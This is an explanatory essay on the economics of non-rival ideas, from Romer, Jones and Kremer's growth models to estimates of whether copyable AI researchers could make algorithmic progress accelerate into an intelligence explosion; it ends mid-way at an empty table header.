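# Freely copyable ideas and the intelligence explosion: the argument and its limits

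## What it means for an idea to be freely copyable

To economists, an idea is a piece of know-how, such as a formula, a design or a computer program. Any number of people can use an idea at the same time without leaving less of it for anyone else. Economists call this property non-rivalry, and since about 1990 it has been central to their explanations of why living standards keep rising.

Non-rivalry also underlies an argument about artificial intelligence. If AI systems can do research, and if people can copy those systems as they copy other software, then the models that economists built to explain ordinary growth can predict progress that keeps speeding up. At the far end of that prediction lies an intelligence explosion, meaning AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. (A few papers reserve the term for something stricter and more mathematical: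 infinite capability in a finite time.)

### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rival if one person's use of it stops anyone else from using it at the same time, and non-rival if one person's use takes nothing away from another's. Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) put non-rivalry at the centre of growth theory. It treats rivalry as purely technological, meaning that it depends on the kind of good and no law can change it.

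A good is excludable if its owner can keep other people from using it, whether by a lock, a patent, encryption or secrecy. Excludability therefore depends on law as well as technology.

Goods can be rival or non-rival, and excludable or non-excludable. *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* (Romer, 1990) gives an example of each of the four combinations. A car is rival and excludable. A parking space at a shopping centre is also rival, since two cars cannot use it at once, but it is close to non-excludable in practice because guarding it would cost more than it is worth. Computer software is non-rival, and copyright or copy protection can make it excludable. The advances in physics that led to the transistor are non-rival and non-excludable, since anyone who understands them can use them.

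Goods that, like software, are non-rival but at least partly excludable matter most for growth, because companies would not pay for research if competitors could take all the results for nothing. Romer collected newspaper reports of theft to show how valuable such goods are. Two former employees of the chemical company Du Pont had demanded $10 million to keep secret how it made Lycra. Another firm had used illicitly acquired drawings and formulas to make replacement blades for General Electric's turbines, which General Electric claimed to have spent more than $200 million designing. The victims could still use what the thieves took. Du Pont, for example, could still make Lycra, but it stood to lose the ability to keep others from making it.

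A non-rival idea can still reach very few people. Romer imagined two identical countries with no contact, whose engineers make the same discoveries in the same order. Either team could stop working without reducing what the world as a whole knows, provided the other team shared its results. Without sharing, both teams have to work, and half of their combined effort goes into duplicate discoveries.

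### Ideas and objects

Romer (1993) later used plainer terms in *Idea gaps and object gaps in economic development*, dividing what a poor country lacks into objects and ideas. Objects are things like factories, roads and raw materials. Charles Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of Romer's work, defines an idea as a set of instructions for using or transforming existing objects to yield more output or more benefit.

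One of Romer's favourite examples is oral rehydration therapy, a treatment for children with diarrhoea. Parents may withhold fluids from a sick child, who can then die of dehydration. Plain water, or water with only a little salt, can also be fatal because it upsets the balance of salts in the body. The remedy is water with salt, a few cheap minerals and some sugar dissolved in the right proportions. In a 2007 interview with the economist Russ Roberts, Romer said that the efficient price of this formula, now that somebody has found it, is zero, since one more family's use of it costs nobody anything. The salt and sugar still have a price, and a spoonful given to one child cannot be given to another.

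Human skill belongs with objects rather than ideas. Romer's example is the ability to add, which is tied to a human body that can be in only one place and work on only a few problems at a time. He pointed out that training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. A person's skill is lost when they die, but any theorem or blueprint they produced remains.

### Three claims in one phrase

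Calling an idea "freely copyable" combines three separate claims: that using the idea does not deplete it, that passing it on takes little time and few resources, and that it is useful in many places. Only the first is true by definition.

Even that one involves some idealisation, as Romer admitted, because a design has to be stored on a physical object such as a sheet of paper or a computer disk. He answered that copying the sheet costs almost nothing compared with creating the design, and that his theory works the same whether copying is free or almost free. This seems right, but an idea that nobody can use up can still be lost. Jones gives the example of Roman concrete, which people forgot how to make and may have had to invent again.

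Whether an idea can be transferred cheaply and quickly is an empirical question, but Romer sometimes came close to making cheap, quick transfer part of the definition of a non-rival good. One of his two descriptions of such a good treats the physical drawing as the good, so the first drawing of a turbine blade costs millions and each later one costs as much as a photocopy. That is true of drawings, but the cost of a photocopy leaves out the work a company must do to understand the drawing and make a working blade from it.

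Romer's own examples show that some ideas are much harder to transfer than others. In one, a writer has deleted the only copy of a 1,000-page manuscript and does not know that file-recovery software exists. A friend who owns the program can copy it for him in a few seconds (illegally) and save him thousands of hours of work. In another, Wal-Mart, the American retailer, built warehouses with loading docks on two opposite sides, so that workers could move goods straight from suppliers' trucks to the trucks bound for the shops and pick up each item once instead of twice. Competitors could see the arrangement and tried to copy it, but Romer told Roberts that they found the details much harder to get than the general plan, and Wal-Mart made a lot of money before they caught up. Secrecy accounts for some of that delay, and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people use without having written it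 down, may account for some of the rest.

Oral rehydration therapy has spread less widely than its low price would suggest. Our World in Data's *Many children who could benefit from oral rehydration therapy for diarrhea still don't receive it* gives the share of children under five with recent diarrhoea who received rehydration salts, based on surveys from 2020 or the most recent earlier year. The share was 17.4% in Chad, 26% in Senegal and 32.8% in Zimbabwe, but 85.3% in Sierra Leone.

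These figures count treatments, so they don't distinguish parents who have never heard of the remedy from those who know about it but can't get the salts. Lack of money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Sierra Leone is a poor country too, and UNICEF's *Diarrhoea remains a leading killer of young children* reports that even in the richest fifth of households, only half of the children with diarrhoea get the salts. A life-saving formula that fits on an index card and costs nothing to use still doesn't reach a large share of the people who need it.

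This is in slight tension with Romer's account for general readers. His Econlib encyclopedia entry, *Compound Rates of Growth*, includes insights about public health among the ideas that poor countries adopt rapidly, on the evidence that life expectancy in those countries has been catching up with the leaders faster than income has. Car design spread more slowly. In the 1980s, Indian factories protected by the government were still making English models from the 1950s. The two accounts can both be true, because public health knowledge may spread quickly compared with car design and still spread slowly compared with how fast anyone could write it down.

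Freely copyable ideas also differ in how widely they are useful. The same entry gives the example of coffee shops, which changed the shape of their cups sometime after 1995 so that one size of lid fitted small, medium and large. This saved shelf space and a few seconds per customer, but it doesn't help a steelworks. The transistor, by contrast, has uses almost everywhere.

Romer thought that it takes millions of small discoveries like the lid to double a country's average income, and he once said that supplying potato chips involves as many subtle ideas as making computer chips. If most new ideas are like these, then a typical one is useful to rather few people, even though it is available to everybody. Oral rehydration therapy is unusually widely useful because children's need for salt and water is much the same in every country, so as an example it may slightly overstate the value of being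 able to copy an idea freely.

### The intelligence explosion and its ingredients

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known early statement of the intelligence explosion argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outperforms even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

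"Unquestionably" is too strong. The argument establishes that each machine can improve on the last, but not how large the improvements would be or how long each would take. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. Improvement never stops, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. Given the right measurements, we can use a growth model to study whether real improvements shrink like this, hold steady or grow.

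Good's reasoning also depends entirely on how clever the machine is. The argument from copying can start from a machine that is only as good as a competent human researcher, as long as people can make a great many copies of it.

Developers train a model by running very large amounts of data through a program and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it until it performs well. The final numbers, called the model's weights, are stored in a file and hold what the model has learned. Like a blueprint, the file is non-rival, and its owner can make it excludable by keeping it on a private server. The developer pays for the training once and can then copy the trained model, whereas a second mathematician costs as much to educate as the first.

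However, a file of weights does nothing until somebody runs it, and running it takes compute, meaning computing hardware and time on it. Compute is rival, because a chip busy with one job has less time for others. Developers need it to train models, test research ideas and run copies of a finished model. Compute limits the use of weights roughly as salt limits the use of the rehydration formula, which itself never runs out.

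Better ideas can make a fixed supply of compute achieve more. Algorithmic efficiency measures this gain as the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. If a new training method reaches the same level with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Economists write the stock of ideas in a growth model as A, and in models of AI research, A often stands for algorithmic efficiency.

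The effect of more researchers on the flow of new ideas is usually expressed as an elasticity, the percentage by which the flow rises when the number of researchers rises by 1%. If 10% more researchers produce about 5% more new ideas a year, the elasticity is 0.5. For large changes, the elasticity works as an exponent, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies the yearly flow of ideas by 2^0.5, or about 1.4, and doubling the flow takes four times as many researchers. A million copies of an AI researcher could therefore add far less than a million times the output of one.

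### The argument in five steps

1. **Ideas are non-rival.** A formula that serves one user can serve a billion, and nobody has to discover it again for each of them.

2. **So output per person depends on the total stock of ideas.** One more computer makes one worker more productive, as Jones puts it, while the code for the first spreadsheet could do the same for any number of workers. (Underneath lies a replication argument: a firm that wants to double its output needs a second factory but no second design.) In practice the gain reaches only those workers who get hold of the idea and have a use for it, so the claims about cheap transfer and wide usefulness already matter here.

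3. **So the number of researchers matters.** More researchers find more ideas, and the ideas can benefit everyone. Romer told Roberts that growth had kept up over the past century partly because more and more people, with longer and longer training, had gone into the work of discovery.

4. **AI can be a researcher that people copy.** A human researcher takes decades to raise and educate. Another copy of an AI researcher takes a duplicate of the weights and enough compute to run it, so the research workforce could grow as fast as the supply of chips, or faster if each copy comes to need less compute.

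5. **So progress can feed on itself.** AI researchers find ideas that raise algorithmic efficiency. The same chips can then run more copies, or more capable ones, which find further ideas. For the loop to speed up, each round has to yield enough new ideas to make up for whatever extra difficulty the next round brings, and the ideas have to get back into working AI systems quickly.

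## How non-rival ideas make growth depend on the number of researchers

Ordinary growth theory holds that more researchers make everybody richer, and the claim does not depend on AI. Economists can write it as an equation, so they can check it against the past century and, much more roughly, the past million years.

### The second factory

Romer imagined a company that makes disk drives. Its engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive. A $10 million factory with 100 workers then produces 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer's paper has "2 trillion megabytes", presumably an error for 2 trillion bytes.) To double its output, the company can build an identical factory and hire another 100 workers. It needs no more engineering, because the second factory can use the same design.

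Write A for the stock of ideas, X for all the objects used in production, including workers, and F(A, X) for output. Then

F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X)

Now suppose the company had also put twice as much engineering into the design, and that 20,000 hours would have produced a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make. Two factories would then turn out 6 million megabytes, three times the original output from twice the inputs. In general,

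F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X)

Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Romer made up the factor of three, but the inequality holds whenever additional ideas are useful. It also holds when some of the objects are very hard to duplicate. Jones gives the example of an antibiotic that needs rare ingredients and expert chemists. The ingredients and chemists are scarce objects and belong in X, but the instructions for making the drug need to be invented only once.

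Things would be different if a design could serve only one factory at a time. The second factory would need its own 10,000 hours of engineering, and doubling both ideas and objects would exactly double output. What each worker could produce would then depend on ideas per worker, just as it depends on computers per worker. A country with twice as many people and twice as many ideas would be no richer per person. (This isn't a straw man. Jones notes that Zvi Griliches, an economist who thought hard about where knowledge belongs in such equations, treated it in 1979 as one more kind of rival capital.)

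Because ideas are non-rival, the larger country would be richer per person. We still have to specify how many ideas a given number of researchers will find.

### Romer's law and Jones's correction

Romer's answer in 1990 was the equation

Ȧ = δHA

The dot means a rate of change, so Ȧ is the number of new ideas per year. H is the human capital used in research, roughly the number of researchers weighted by years of training, and δ is a constant that sets how productive they are. A appears on the right because researchers build on what others have found, so an engineer today gets more done than an equally well-trained engineer did a century ago.

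Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, Ȧ/A = δH. A research workforce of constant size therefore produces constant percentage growth forever, and doubling the workforce doubles the growth rate permanently.

That is a very strong claim, and Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model", since it follows from making research output exactly proportional to A. He defended the choice by arguing that there was no sign in recent history of research opportunities running out.

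One of Jones's two objections was that the growth rate of productivity had stayed roughly level for decades while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Under Romer's law, the growth rate should have risen sharply.

The other objection is that Romer's equation makes non-rivalry, the property his paper made famous, unnecessary for explaining growth. In the equation, a fixed number of researchers can make A grow exponentially, so living standards would rise even if ideas were rival. If 100 people had to divide up a stock of ideas that grew by 2% a year, each person's share would also grow by 2% a year.

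Jones proposed a correction in 1995, and its general form is

Ȧ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

- L is the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) is the elasticity of new ideas with respect to researchers. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas a year. If they partly duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the stock of them grows.
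- δ is again a constant for the productivity of research.

The role of β is easier to see after dividing by A:

Ȧ/A = δL^λ / A^β

With β = 0 and λ = 1, this is Romer's law, except that it counts researchers instead of measuring their training. With β = 1, a researcher finds the same number of ideas each year however large the stock is, so each year's new ideas are a smaller percentage of the stock. With β above 1, each researcher finds fewer ideas per year as the stock grows.

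### What the equation implies for growth

Suppose the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n. For the growth rate of ideas to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction above have to grow at the same rate. The top, L^λ, grows at λn. The bottom, A^β, grows at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

long-run growth rate of A = λn/β

If λ = 1, β = 3 and n = 3% a year, the stock of ideas grows by 1% a year and doubles in about 70 years.

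If the number of researchers stopped growing, they would keep finding ideas, but the growth rate would fall towards zero. With β = 3 and an initial growth rate of 1% a year, the next doubling of A would take about 230 years and the one after that nearly 1,900.

A one-off increase in the number of researchers also does much less than under Romer's law, because it raises growth only temporarily. Suppose the workforce doubles overnight and then goes back to growing by 3% a year. The growth rate of A jumps from 1% to 2%, because twice as many people are searching for ideas. But because A is now rising faster, new ideas get harder to find more quickly, and growth slips back to about 1.6% after ten years, 1.3% after 23 years and eventually 1%. In the long run, A^β has to rise by the same factor as L^λ, so the stock of ideas is 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, times as large as it would otherwise have been.

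If the whole population also grows by 3% a year while ideas grow by 1%, ideas per person fall by about 2% a year. If ideas were rival, people would therefore be getting poorer. They get richer only because ideas are non-rival, so each person can use the entire stock.

Jones uses this to explain why American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. An important part of his explanation is that the country kept putting more people and money into research. He admits that the explanation requires β to stay constant throughout, and that there is no obvious reason why it should. Ideas might be like diamonds in a mine, with rich veins scattered among poor ones and perhaps a limited total.

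### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The size of β has to be estimated from data. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues divided the growth rate of a measure of progress by the number of researchers working on it, and called the result research productivity. Romer's law implies that this ratio stays constant.

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That pace, about 35% a year, held from 1971 to 2014, but keeping it up took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by about 7% a year. For the United States as a whole, they estimate that research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same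 rate.

Drawing on a 2019 draft of that paper, Jones puts β at about 1/4 for chips, 1 for data on individual firms and 3 for the whole economy. β is lowest for chips, even though research productivity fell faster there than in the economy as a whole, because β measures the added difficulty per doubling of A, not per year. At these values, each doubling of the number of transistors cuts research productivity by about 16%, and those doublings came every two years. Doubling the whole economy's productivity cuts research productivity by seven-eighths, but takes decades.

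Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result for chips depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity in the same data rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because the number of transistors added each year grew more than a millionfold while the number of researchers grew 18-fold.

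Both descriptions fit Jones's equation. With λ = 1 and β = 1/4, the number of transistors each researcher adds rises in proportion to A^(3/4), while the percentage each researcher adds falls in proportion to 1/A^(1/4). The objection therefore applies more to the paper's title than to its estimate of β. Bloom and colleagues conceded in the paper that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title.

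Guzey and colleagues have a stronger objection, which is that the definition of an idea changes from one field to another. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted years of life saved, so each idea adds a fixed amount. In farming they counted percentage gains, even though crop yields had been rising in roughly a straight line. This makes it hard to compare the fields, or to conclude that ideas in any everyday sense are getting harder to find "everywhere we look".

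Another criticism is that these measures don't distinguish a shortage of ideas from a failure to use them. If farmers don't buy a better seed, yields stagnate however good the research was. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports a 2025 paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who counted patents instead. They found that the average firm's patents per dollar of research spending had not fallen since 1977, and that "breakthrough" patents per dollar had tripled. They classed a patent as a breakthrough if its wording was unlike that of earlier patents but like that of later ones. The article concludes that the problem is in markets, which no longer let the most productive firms grow at the expense of the others.

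Patent counts are a rough measure of ideas, since they can also rise when firms become quicker to file. The market explanation doesn't fit chips very well, because the transistors being counted are on chips that companies already make. But it could matter a good deal for the whole-economy figure, where β = 3 may partly reflect ideas that exist but haven't spread. That figure therefore probably overstates how hard research itself is getting.

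### More people, more ideas, more people

In Jones's equation, the number of researchers grows at a rate set outside the model. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, asked what happens if ideas determine how many people there are to look for new ones.

Kremer assumed that technology limited population for most of history. Land is fixed, so as the population grows each person produces less, until income is only just high enough to keep the population steady. A better plough raises income for a while, but the population then grows until income is back where it started. The lasting effect of the plough is a larger population.

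Kremer also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and because inventions are non-rival, everyone can use them. In the simplest version of the model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, P. Since technology sets the limit on population, the growth rate of population is also proportional to P:

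Ṗ/P = cP

where c is a constant. Under ordinary exponential growth, the growth rate stays the same and every doubling takes equally long. Here the growth rate doubles whenever the population does, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times then add up to a finite total, and the equation gives an infinite population on a definite date. Three electrical engineers who fitted a similar curve in 1960 arrived at Friday, 13 November 2026, presumably as a joke.

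The record looks surprisingly like this, at least until recently. In the figures Kremer used, world population rose from 265 million in the year 1000 to 545 million in 1600, 1.2 billion in 1850, 2.5 billion in 1950 and 5.3 billion in 1990. Population roughly doubled each time, over 600, 250, 100 and then 40 years. In data going back to one million BC, Kremer found that annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

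Romer would have objected to predicting growth from the number of people, because his model makes growth depend on human capital. He used it to explain why a huge home market had not made China or India grow fast. Kremer accepted that people in poor, crowded countries may invent less, but argued that such differences average out over very long periods.

Kremer also modeled the loop with Jones's more general equation, which shows how much the acceleration depends on β. Let s be the share of output that goes to landowners, which in this model also determines how many more people a better technology can feed. Population growth is then proportional to P^(λ−sβ), so it speeds up only if λ is greater than sβ. Kremer set s to 1/3 and assumed that in modern times technology grows by 2% a year and population by 1%. Fitting both the ancient and the modern record then required λ = 6/5 and β = 3/5, which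 makes the exponent 1.

With λ = 1 and the β of 3 from the American data, the exponent is zero, and population would have grown at a constant rate. Much of the gap between the two values of β arises because Kremer counted people as research effort, while Bloom and colleagues counted research itself, which has grown far faster than population. The result also depends on land's share. If it is only 1/10, a figure Kremer uses when he adds capital to the model, the exponent with β = 3 is 0.7 and population growth still accelerates. The same feedback loop can therefore produce explosive growth or only steady growth, depending on a few numbers that nobody knows well.

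### How good are the ancient numbers?

Researchers usually estimate prehistoric populations by multiplying the inhabited area of the world by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers. Critics point out that these estimates therefore rise whenever people settle a new continent. People may have moved because the climate changed, so a rising estimate is weak evidence that technology was improving.

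Kremer's sources also give very different population estimates. For 4000 BC, the atlas he mainly relied on gives 7 million people, and another source gives 86.5 million. For the year 1, three of his sources give 133, 170 and 300 million.

Kremer replies that random errors should hide the pattern instead of creating it. If an estimate for some year is too low, growth after that year looks too fast, so small populations will seem to grow quickly, which is the opposite of what he found. He got similar results from four sets of estimates, and from the years after 200 BC alone. This is a fair answer to the concern about random error, but not to the concern that the method used to make the estimates builds growth in. It seems safe to say that population growth sped up enormously over the last ten thousand years, but it is much less certain that it rose in smooth proportion to population. A few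 large jumps, such as farming and the industrial revolution, could produce a similar curve. Kremer could find a break at 1800 when he dropped the data after 1960.

### Regions that the sea cut off

A better test would compare several worlds that started out alike but had different numbers of people. Something close to this happened around 10,000 BC, when the ice caps melted and rising seas flooded the land bridges between continents. For thousands of years afterwards, the peoples on either side had almost no contact. If larger populations find more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. Kremer compared the regions as of about 1500, just after Columbus's voyage.

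| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Technology, as Kremer describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 | The most advanced |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | No boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles |
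| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | The inhabitants had died out |

The places rank in the same order by technology as by size, and Kremer calculates that the odds of this happening by luck are 1 in 120. The Tasmanians even lost the ability to make bone tools, which archaeologists have found there from early on. In *How to Get Rich*, the geographer Jared Diamond estimates that about 4,000 people were stranded on Tasmania and about 200 on Flinders Island. Their rafts became waterlogged and sank after about a dozen hours, so they could not reach the mainland.

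Five regions are a very small sample, and they differed in much more than size. The larger ones may also have had better land, or more plants and animals worth domesticating. When Kremer fitted his model to Europe, Asia and Africa and used it to predict population density in the others, it was about right for Australia but predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, less than a sixth of the real figure.

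The comparison is more convincing as evidence that contact matters. People on the mainland used spear-throwers throughout, but the Tasmanians had no way to learn of this, so they didn't benefit from the idea being non-rival. Diamond argues in *Jared Diamond Talk* that almost every other society in history got most of its technology from outside. Britain, a milder case, fell behind the continent after the sea cut it off in about 5500 BC, and then immigrants brought farming and, later, metalworking.

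In Jones's equation, L therefore has to count everyone whose ideas can reach the place in question. Kremer remarks that Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but isn't short of ideas, because it can use what the rest of the world invents.

### Why the loop broke

World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and then slowed, even though there were more people than ever. Kremer's explanation starts from the limit on how many children people can have. As long as technology improved slowly, population could grow just as fast, and income per person stayed flat. As the number of inventors grew, technology eventually improved faster than population could grow, and income per person started to rise.

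Higher income means more surviving children in poor societies but tends to mean fewer in richer ones. When wages rise, parents, especially mothers, give up more income by spending time on children. Parents also begin to invest more in each child. *Biogeography and Economic Development* (2002) summarises a model by Oded Galor and David Weil in which technological progress itself leads parents to switch from having many children to educating a few.

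So new ideas stopped increasing the population, though a larger population still produced more ideas. Research effort kept growing anyway, because countries moved a rising share of their people into research. In the United States, research effort has grown about 20-fold since the 1930s, far faster than the population. But the share can't pass 100%, so in the long run the number of human researchers can grow only as fast as the population. If the population stops growing, n falls to zero and so does λn/β. The old loop could restart only if ideas could again increase the number of researchers, which copyable AI systems that do research would make possible.

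## How copyable researchers could turn growth into an explosion

Copyable researchers could restart Kremer's loop, because better ideas would let the same chips run more AI researchers. Whether growth explodes would depend on how many researchers each improvement adds and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

### A finding, a file and a running copy

Suppose an engineer discovers how to train a model with half the usual compute. The finding is non-rival, so every team in the company can use it at the same time. But human skill is rival, so each person who wants to use the finding has to read the write-up, try the method and learn where it fails.

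If a trained model has learned to use a method well, every copy of its weights has the same skill without having to be taught.

A running copy is rival again, because it occupies chips. Skill and working hours always come together in a human expert. An AI researcher's skill can be in any number of places at once, but its working hours are still scarce, and the company has to buy them as compute.

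*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, estimates how many AI researchers one company's chips could already run. It puts OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing OpenAI's daily capacity by that figure gives 20 million researchers. The paper allows for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that the leading AI companies employ.

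This estimate is generous because it assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that all the compute OpenAI has for running models would go to these researchers, leaving none for customers. But even 1% of the central figure is 200,000 researchers, so copies could still far outnumber human staff.

The workforce could also grow without any new chips. Chan and colleagues expect that efficiency improvements at the current pace would expand it 100-fold within months or years, far more than American research effort has grown since the 1930s.

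### Putting the copies into Jones's equation

Jones's equation from the previous section was

Ȧ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

For AI research, A is algorithmic efficiency, and it has risen quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to train a language model as good as GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019, when GPT-2 was released, and 2026.

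Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the stock of compute, C, stays fixed. If an AI researcher needs ten chips, a million chips can run 100,000 of them. If a better algorithm cuts the requirement to five chips, the same million can run 200,000. Research labour is therefore proportional to compute times efficiency, and with suitable units

L = C·A

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

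Ȧ = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/A = δC^λ A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of efficiency has two effects on the growth rate. It doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it makes further improvements harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises and progress accelerates. Economists usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. (Some papers use the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β.)

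The result has the same form as Kremer's, where population growth sped up if λ was greater than sβ. With his value of 1/3 for s, doubling technology supported eight times as many people. Doubling algorithmic efficiency only doubles the number of AI researchers, so each turn of the AI loop adds less labour than a turn of Kremer's, though it avoids the years people take to grow up.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) traces the basic argument to the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff, in 1985, and Hans Moravec. Solomonoff imagined AIs taking over the research that keeps Moore's law going. Each time they doubled the speed of computers, they would think twice as fast. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and computing speed would become infinite after four years. This calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of each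 improvement, which Jones's β accounts for.

Cunningham and colleagues credit the economic version of the argument to Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who worked out when automation could produce explosive growth, and to Tom Davidson, who built an early formal model of an AI takeoff in 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has run for at least 200 years. They were also cautious about explosive growth, because growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

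### Two worked cases

Take λ = 0.5 and β = 0.35. Then r is about 1.4 and λ−β is 0.15. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.15, or about 1.11, so the next doubling takes about 10% less time. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 3.6, the third 3.2 and the eleventh 1.4. As in Kremer's simplest model, the doubling times add up to a finite total:

4 / (1 − 0.901) ≈ 40 months

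On a graph, efficiency climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line at month 40, which mathematicians call a vertical asymptote.

If λ stays at 0.5 but β is 0.7, then r is about 0.7, and each doubling takes 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as long as the one before. The first three doublings take 4, 4.6 and 5.3 months. Efficiency still rises without limit, but its growth rate keeps falling. Ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000 times, take nearly seven years, compared with 26 months in the accelerating case.

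Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models believes the quantity would really become infinite at the asymptote. The equation is supposed to fit only for a while, as exponential growth does for bacteria in a dish. It also treats feedback as continuous, although in practice each round of improvement takes time.

Progress in the accelerating case also speeds up more gradually for most of its course than the asymptote suggests. Efficiency has to rise about 4.6 million-fold before progress runs ten times as fast as it did at the start. The model reaches that point after 36 months, and all further acceleration happens in the last four months before the asymptote. Anyone who expects a large acceleration from these values of λ and β is therefore also assuming that software can improve enormously.

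### A large jump at the start

Both cases start with an assumed doubling time of 4 months, which is close to the recent pace with mostly human researchers. Full automation could speed up that pace immediately by adding a lot of labour.

Suppose it multiplied research labour by 100. With λ = 0.5, discoveries would arrive ten times as fast, and the first doubling would take about 12 days. Even with β = 0.7, the first ten doublings would take about 8 months, compared with more than three years at the old pace. This would be an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense of the term, even though r is below 1 and progress slows from the first day.

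So r determines whether the loop keeps speeding up, but not how fast it runs at the start. People who treat r = 1 as the dividing line between an explosion and business as usual overlook this starting speed.

One reason to doubt such a large jump is that the calculation leaves out the compute all those researchers would need for experiments. Chan and colleagues also point out that economists have validated these equations mostly on growth of a few percent a year, and that the equations may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers are available.

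### Estimates of r

On a path of steady growth, Jones's equation gives a growth rate for A of λn/β, where n is the growth rate of research effort. Dividing by n gives

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of research effort

If efficiency doubles every time research effort doubles, r is 1. This makes it possible to estimate r without knowing λ and β separately.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025. Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three subfields of AI and measured research effort in each by the number of different people who had published papers. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, which is enough for acceleration, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% intervals are 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for the third subfield, so only the interval for language models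 lies entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues average the three sets of central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is how long software improvements have recently taken to halve the compute needed for training. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

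The value of λ in this calculation is surprisingly high, since Jones's λ is normally at most 1. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the yield of ideas by about 2.6, as if researchers helped one another far more than they duplicated one another's work. The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference λ−β, while r is the ratio λ/β, so the same r can produce very different speeds. If r stays at about 1.4 but λ is 0.5, reaching ten times the initial pace takes about 44 months instead of 17, and efficiency has to rise about 15 million-fold instead of a few hundred-fold. The five-week figure is therefore much less certain than the claim that r is above 1, which is itself uncertain.

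Chan and colleagues list several other problems with the estimates:

- **Growing compute.** AI companies used far more compute each year during the period of the data. Some ideas work well only at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If chips had stayed fixed, these ideas would have helped less, so the true r for a software-only intelligence explosion may be lower.
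- **Missing improvements.** Most estimates count only advances in the first and longest stage of training. They leave out later training and better software around the model, so r could be higher.
- **Counting authors.** A narrow definition of a field leaves out people whose work contributed to it, while a broad one includes people whose work didn't. Either mistake distorts r if the two groups grew at different rates.
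- **The wrong kind of efficiency.** The estimates measure the compute needed to train a model. The number of copies in L = C·A depends on the compute needed to run one, and nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mainly uses the second kind of efficiency and compares the result with earlier estimates, including those by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) and Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024).

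| Estimate | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
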